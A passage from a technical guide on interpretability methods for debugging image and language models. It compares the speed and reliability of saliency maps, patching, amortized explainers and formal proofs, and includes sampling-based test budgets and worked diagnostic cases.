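TAM is a faster option for single words and builds its map from the model's internal activations. On the same model, it took 5 seconds, and its brightest point fell inside the named object's box 54 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for EAGLE. On LLaVA-1.5, an older model, TAM scored 18 percent and EAGLE 81 percent. A fast method that is useful on one model can therefore be nearly useless on another, and testing it on a few pictures with known objects is enough to find out.

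Chen and colleagues also used EAGLE on wrong answers to questions such as whether a picture contains a snowboard. When the model wrongly said yes, they searched for regions that supported "no" and then removed the regions that worked against that answer. In one picture, a surfboard caused the error. In another, the model missed a spoon partly covered by a fork, and hiding the head of the fork was enough for the model to find the spoon.

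Gu and colleagues tried to correct such answers with a single TRACE mask that keeps 10 of 64 image regions and hides the rest. On RePOPE, a set of questions about whether objects are present, the mask corrected 255 of 270 wrong answers from a small Qwen model (94.44 percent) and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-1.5 (96.00 percent). LLaVA-CAM and IGOS++ corrected between 68 and 73 percent, even though a correct answer at any point along their insertion curves counted as a success. TRACE took 16 to 22 seconds per image, about as long as the gradient methods.

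These rates show that the model can answer correctly from some small set of regions in nearly every picture. They are much weaker evidence that the hidden regions caused the mistake, because TRACE tries up to 160 masks and keeps the one that most favours the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, any switch corrects a wrong answer. If 2 percent of random masks switched the answer, 160 independent tries would find one 96 percent of the time. When the mistake is a false "yes", hiding most of the picture may be enough to get a "no".

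As a control, the developer could run the same search on questions the model answered correctly, looking for masks that produce a wrong answer. If that also works 90 percent of the time, a successful repair is little evidence of what caused the original mistake. The method also can't correct mistakes automatically, because someone has to know the right answer before the search begins. The surfboard is a possible cause that the developer can test by removing only surfboards from many pictures and counting how many false snowboards disappear.

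### Patching inside the network

Researchers also choose between a quick estimate and a slow test when they look for the internal parts of a model that produce an answer. In activation patching, the slow test, they run the model on two similar prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They copy one internal value, or activation, from the Italian run into the French one and measure how far the output moves from "Paris" towards "Rome". Testing 10,000 components this way takes 10,000 forward passes.

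Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once with a gradient. If a is a component's activation in the French run, a′ its activation in the Italian run, and M the "Rome" logit minus the "Paris" logit, the estimated effect is

- (a′ − a) × ∂M/∂a

with the derivative taken in the French run. This requires two forward passes and one backward pass, or about four forward-equivalents for the whole network. The formula is a close relative of input times gradient, with the Italian run as the baseline, and it fails in similar ways.

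Attention is a common source of error in gradient estimates because the softmax flattens out near 0 and 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, with a weight of 0.99 on one, and patching would reduce that weight to 0.01. The true change is −0.98. The slope of the softmax at 0.99 is only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the difference between the two tokens' raw attention scores changes by −9.19, so the gradient estimate is −0.09, about a tenth of the true change. Errors also matter more when a component's direct effect on the output opposes its effect through later layers. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can hide the net effect or reverse its sign.

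*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari et al., 2025) measured how well gradient-based estimates match real patching. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006. Replacing the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation raised it to 0.956 with about the same computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate the parts of a network behind a behaviour, still found gradient-based attribution among the best approaches, along with methods that train a mask over the network. Some of the gradient-based versions it tested use Integrated Gradients instead of a single gradient.

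A developer can rank components with attribution patching and then patch the top 50 individually, which takes 50 more forward passes. This exposes false alarms but not important components that were ranked too low. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked components gives a rough estimate of how many were missed.

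## Deciding when to pay for a stronger test

Ranking a network's components with a gradient and then patching the top 50 follows a strategy that also works for photographs and prompts. A cheap score suggests what to test, and the developer then tests it directly. For a saliency map, the procedure has six steps:

1. State the claim, including the images and the output it covers. "The model uses the tag" is too vague. "Erasing the tag changes the label of at least one in ten tagged horse photographs" is specific enough to test.
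2. Name the result that would refute the claim, before looking at any maps.
3. Make a cheap map, such as a gradient or Grad-CAM map, for the output in the claim.
4. Run the quick checks on it, such as the short randomization test and a second baseline if the method uses one.
5. Change the suspected feature and run the model again.
6. Go on to a search or a proof only if its result could change the decision.

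Steps 3 and 4 help find a suspect, so a developer who already has one can skip to step 5, where the investigation will often end.

Bilodeau and colleagues also conclude from their impossibility theorem that once a developer has defined the task precisely, simply running the model many times can beat more elaborate attribution methods. They mention a study that used Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, to judge the rules for which patients may join a clinical trial. The researchers took values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, their measure of how well the treatment worked. But a Shapley value is an average over combinations of rules, so a rule that raises the ratio in some combinations and lowers it in others can also score zero. Removing a rule from a particular trial and recalculating the ratio is enough to show the effect of dropping it there.

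### What one edit can tell

Suppose a developer suspects that a classifier relies on a copyright tag. They erase the tag from 200 horse photographs and paste it onto 200 car photographs. Running the model on every original and edited copy takes 800 forward passes. Adding a control edit of the same size elsewhere in each photograph brings the total to 1,200. A greedy search over 64 regions takes 2,080 passes for a single photograph, and Integrated Gradients with 20 steps would take the equivalent of 24,000 forward passes for all 400 photographs.

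The edits also reveal more than Integrated Gradients, which can't distinguish the OR model from the AND model. Erasing the tag tests whether the model needs it, and pasting the tag onto a car tests whether the tag can produce the answer "horse" without a horse. Both edits are worth doing, because erasing the tag alone would miss the OR case.

A clumsy edit can mislead, for instance if a black rectangle over the tag adds new edges. Image generators make cleaner edits, but Cooke and colleagues warn that their edited radiographs may contain subtle changes that people can't see. One check is to have the generator redraw an image without adding anything and see how far the prediction moves. Editing can also take longer than running the model. Without a graphics card, the tool from Cooke and colleagues takes up to 30 seconds per image, so 400 edits could take more than three hours.

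### A budget for 10,000 images

An edit needs a suspect, and a developer with 10,000 images and no suspect has to decide how much to spend on finding one. These are the costs of some plans, with 64 regions per image and one forward pass for each set of regions tested:

| Plan | Forward-equivalents | Share of the full search |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map for every image | 30,000 | 0.1% |
| Gradient maps for all, greedy search on 200 | 446,000 | 2.1% |
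| Integrated Gradients (20 steps) for every image | 600,000 | 2.9% |
| TRACE mask for every image | 1,600,000 | 7.7% |
| Greedy search on every image | 20,800,000 | 100% |

The second plan takes less compute than giving every image a slightly better gradient map, and it also checks the gradient maps. For each of the 200 images, the developer can compare the model's output when it is given only the gradient's top eight regions with its output when it is given only the search's top eight. If the gradient's regions do nearly as well, the other 9,800 maps are probably good enough to suggest possible causes of a bug. If they do much worse, the developer knows not to rely on those maps.

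Whether the time saved matters depends on the model's speed. At 1,000 forward passes per second, a realistic rate for a small classifier, the full search takes under six hours and could run overnight. A person would need almost 28 hours to look at 10,000 results for ten seconds each, so reviewing the results takes longer than the search. At 10 passes per second, the full search takes 24 days and the second plan takes about 12 hours.

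### Choosing the 200

Some of the 200 images should be chosen at random, because only a random sample lets us generalize to the other 9,800. The rest of the 200 can be images where a failure is more likely or would do more harm.

Inputs with low decision margins are good first candidates for a stronger test, because a small change is more likely to alter a decision near the threshold and the margin takes no extra computation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) introduced *VeriX+*, a method for finding provably sufficient sets of pixels. For a digit classifier, these sets averaged 399 pixels for wrong predictions and 177 for correct ones, and their size was competitive with the model's confidence at detecting errors. But each proof took about 28 seconds for a similar network, while the confidence comes with the prediction, so detecting errors is not a good enough reason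 to compute proofs.

Margins can miss a shortcut completely, because a model that relies on a tag may be very confident. Disagreement between saliency methods can reveal some of these cases. The developer can add a Grad-CAM map for every image, which takes at most another 30,000 forward-equivalents, then average both maps over the same 64 regions and select the images where the rankings differ most. A disagreement is a reason to test an image, though it doesn't show that either map is wrong.

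High-stakes cases belong on the list whatever their maps look like. For a diagnostic model, these might be patients for whom a missed finding would delay urgent treatment. If there are too many, the developer can sample them at random.

Whether a map looks odd is a poor sole criterion for running a stronger test. In the chest-radiograph study, maps for wrong predictions highlighted the chest about as often as maps for correct ones, so testing only odd-looking maps would miss most errors. It would also lead to unnecessary tests when a map looks odd because of speckle or a badly chosen baseline. Whether a map looks odd also depends on where a person expects the evidence to be, so a map that highlights a shortcut inside the object, such as a logo on a car's bonnet, may never look suspicious.

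### What a random sample shows

Suppose a fraction p of the 10,000 images would fail some test, for example because erasing the tag changes the label. The chance that n randomly chosen images all pass is

- (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.05 and n = 59, this is 0.048. So if 59 random images all pass, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the images would fail. The same reasoning gives limits for other results:

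| Random images tested | Failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 59 | 1 | 8% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

Testing 59 images takes 118 forward passes with edits and about 123,000 with greedy searches. The 59 searches fit within the plan above and leave 141 for the selected cases. The calculation must exclude those 141 cases because the developer chose them for being unusual.

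A limit of 5 percent allows almost 500 failures among the 10,000 images. If a shortcut affects 1 percent of them, a random sample of 59 has a 55 percent chance of containing no example of it. Clustering the maps, as with the horse photographs, is a better way to find something that rare. The limit also applies only to the collection the sample came from, so a clean result at one hospital may not hold at another.

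### Explainers trained to imitate slow methods

A team that needs scores that take a lot of computation for every image can train a second network to predict them. Researchers call this network an amortized explainer because the computation used to train it is spread over all the maps it later produces.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, trained an explainer to output SHAP scores in one forward pass without computing any SHAP scores in advance. Each training step works like this:

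1. Draw a training image, a class and a random set s of image regions.
2. Let the explainer assign a score φ_i to each region.
3. Compute the output v(s) with only the regions in s visible, and v(∅) with none visible.
4. Adjust the explainer to reduce (v(s) − v(∅) − Σ φ_i)², where the sum covers the regions in s.

An ideal explainer trained this way gives exact SHAP scores if the sets come from a particular distribution and the scores for all regions add up to the total change in output. For images, the researchers dropped the second condition because the maps worked well without it.

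FastSHAP was tested on a classifier for ImageNette photographs. KernelSHAP, the slow method in the table, estimates the same scores separately for each image from many random sets. Inclusion and exclusion are versions of the insertion and deletion areas. The explanation times were measured for 1,000 images and multiplied by ten.

| Method | Training | Explaining 10,000 images | Inclusion (high is good) | Exclusion (low is good) |
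|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | None | 3 minutes | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| FastSHAP | 2.4 hours | 24 seconds | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.2 hours | 4.1 days | 0.82 | 0.61 |

FastSHAP scored slightly worse than KernelSHAP on inclusion but clearly better on exclusion, probably because KernelSHAP's estimates were still noisy. Both differences were larger on CIFAR-10, where FastSHAP scored 0.78 against KernelSHAP's 0.86 on inclusion and 0.42 against 0.54 on exclusion, where lower is better. Including training, FastSHAP takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 125 ImageNette images, but it takes more than half a million images to overtake Grad-CAM, so speed alone is no reason to replace Grad-CAM.

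KernelSHAP's row includes training time because both it and FastSHAP ran on a surrogate, a copy of the classifier trained to handle masked images. Jethani and colleagues prefer a surrogate because the scores then reflect the information each region carries. When debugging, a developer usually wants to know what the original classifier does with a region, so a bug found using the surrogate still needs checking in the original.

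*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains an explainer called AHA directly on insertion and deletion. During training, AHA scores the regions, and the program masks them in order of score and uses the resulting outputs to improve the scoring. An ordinary ranking gives no useful gradient because it changes in jumps, so the method uses a soft ranking, in which a region can be partly masked.

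A comparison of AHA with other methods used 50,000 photographs and a vision transformer, and averaged over black, grey and blurred baselines. LeGrad is a gradient method designed for transformers, and TIS measures the effect of removing many different sets of patches.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.498 | 0.286 | 0.014 |
| LeGrad | 0.567 | 0.167 | 0.006 |
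| AHA | 0.611 | 0.138 | 0.016 |
| TIS | 0.638 | 0.142 | 1.167 |
| AHA with three refinement steps | 0.649 | 0.122 | 0.547 |

The refinement steps briefly retrain the explainer on the image being explained. Without them, AHA was about 70 times as fast as TIS and slightly worse on insertion. Training took one pass through the ImageNet training photographs, with 16 masked versions of each photograph for each of the two measures. TIS could explain 10,000 images in a little over three hours, so at that scale AHA saves time only if its training takes less than that. AHA's scores are also somewhat inflated because it was trained on the same measures used to score it.

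Both kinds of explainer have two further drawbacks for debugging. Schinagl and colleagues point out that every new target model needs a new explainer, and a team fixing bugs may retrain its model every week. An explainer also learns mostly from common images, so its predictions may be worst for the rare ones a developer most needs to understand.

They suit a finished model that has to explain every prediction. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) describes such a case, in which networks replace slow physics simulations. Its explainer needs one pass of its own and two of the model, and on most of the equations it was competitive with slower SHAP estimates and Integrated Gradients. In one network, it also revealed a spike in importance at the exact point of the prediction, which came from connections that copy the input straight to the output.

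An explainer can also fail while producing maps that look sensible. *GRAIL* (2026) trained one to imitate a slow method for time series. Without an extra input giving the position of each time step, the network learned only the average of its training targets. Comparing its maps with the slow method's on a random sample would expose this failure.

### Cheap scores as a starting point

A fast score can also shorten a slow test rather than replace it. This works especially well for proofs, because the verifier still checks every step. A poor score may lead to a larger set or a longer wait, but it can't produce a false proof.

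*VeriX* (2022) tested the usual order, with the least influential pixels first, on ten handwritten digits. Compared with 100 random orders for each digit, the usual order almost always produced a smaller set, often much smaller.

*VeriX+* improved the order in which pixels are tested by using a quickly computed bound on each pixel's effect. It also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half of the remaining pixels can vary together, one query replaces many. If not, the program splits the batch and tries again. For one traffic-sign network, testing in batches and checking the most likely rival classes first cut the average time from 615 to 234 seconds, while the explanation stayed at 529 pixels. Adding the better order cut the time to 150 seconds and the explanation to 334 pixels.

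A gradient map can shorten a greedy search by narrowing the choice of regions, but the search cannot recover any region the map leaves out. Greedy search takes 2,080 passes over 64 regions and only 136 over 16. The gradient may miss an important region, for example because the output has flattened there. Adding a few low-ranked regions at random would show whether this happens often. The search method Less is More also starts from an existing map and refines it by greedy selection.

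Gu and colleagues use some forward passes, rather than gradients, to find a better starting point for the search. Besides TRACE, they tested CoPAIR, which merges the 64 regions into a few large groups, tries each group alone and the best ones in pairs, and starts the main search with the most useful regions. With a convolutional version of CLIP, CoPAIR raised PhaseWin's insertion score from 0.569 to 0.669 and reduced the passes from 1,790 to 1,670, but the deletion score worsened from 0.050 to 0.078. On ResNet-101, CoPAIR saved greedy search about a tenth of its passes and left insertion almost unchanged. The savings are modest because the main search still has to rank all the remaining regions.

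### Two worked cases

Suppose an online shop's new classifier has labelled 60 handbags as shoes. The developer wants to know where to look for the cause, and a wrong lead would waste an hour or so. Grad-CAM maps of the "shoe" output for all 60 images take at most as much compute as 180 forward passes. In 45 of the maps, the bright area covers a small logo in the bottom corner. The developer checks the training data and finds that nearly every photograph with this logo came from a shoe supplier.

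The team decides to crop the bottom strip from all photographs and retrain. It then measures accuracy on new photographs of handbags with the logo and on the ordinary test set. If the logo was not the cause, the handbag errors will remain. If the crop cuts off too much of the products, accuracy on the ordinary test set will fall. The gradient map is adequate here because the repair is easy to test and undo. A search for the smallest sufficient set of regions would not change what the team does next.

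Suppose a hospital is considering a pneumonia detector from an outside company. The letters that mark a patient's left or right side misled the COVID-19 detectors, so the hospital wants to know whether they affect this one too. The company's maps highlight the lungs in almost every radiograph. These maps aren't enough evidence, because the detector might be able to reach a diagnosis from the letters alone even when it could also do so from the lungs alone, and a mistake could harm patients.

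The hospital claims that changing the letters would alter fewer than 1 percent of the detector's decisions on its own patients. To test this, it draws 299 radiographs at random and runs the detector on each original, on a copy without letters, and on a copy with letters in another hospital's style. As a control, it also changes 20 random patches of the same size, one at a time. This takes 23 passes per radiograph and 6,877 in total, which is fewer passes than four greedy searches take.

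If the letters change 12 decisions and the control patches change hardly any, the claim has failed, and the hospital can reject the detector or send it back without further tests. If no decision changes, the letters are probably harmless at this hospital, but something else outside the lungs might still affect the detector's decisions.

To check whether the detector relies on anything outside the lungs, the hospital can take the radiographs flagged as pneumonia, cover the lungs and run the detector again. If it still reports pneumonia in many of them, but not in a blank image, a greedy search of the uncovered parts is worth running. On 50 radiographs, the search would take at most 104,000 passes, and it could show which regions produce the diagnosis. A formal proof would be of little use, because for a network of this size it could cover at best tiny changes in brightness, and swapping a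 letter on the radiograph changes the pixels far more.
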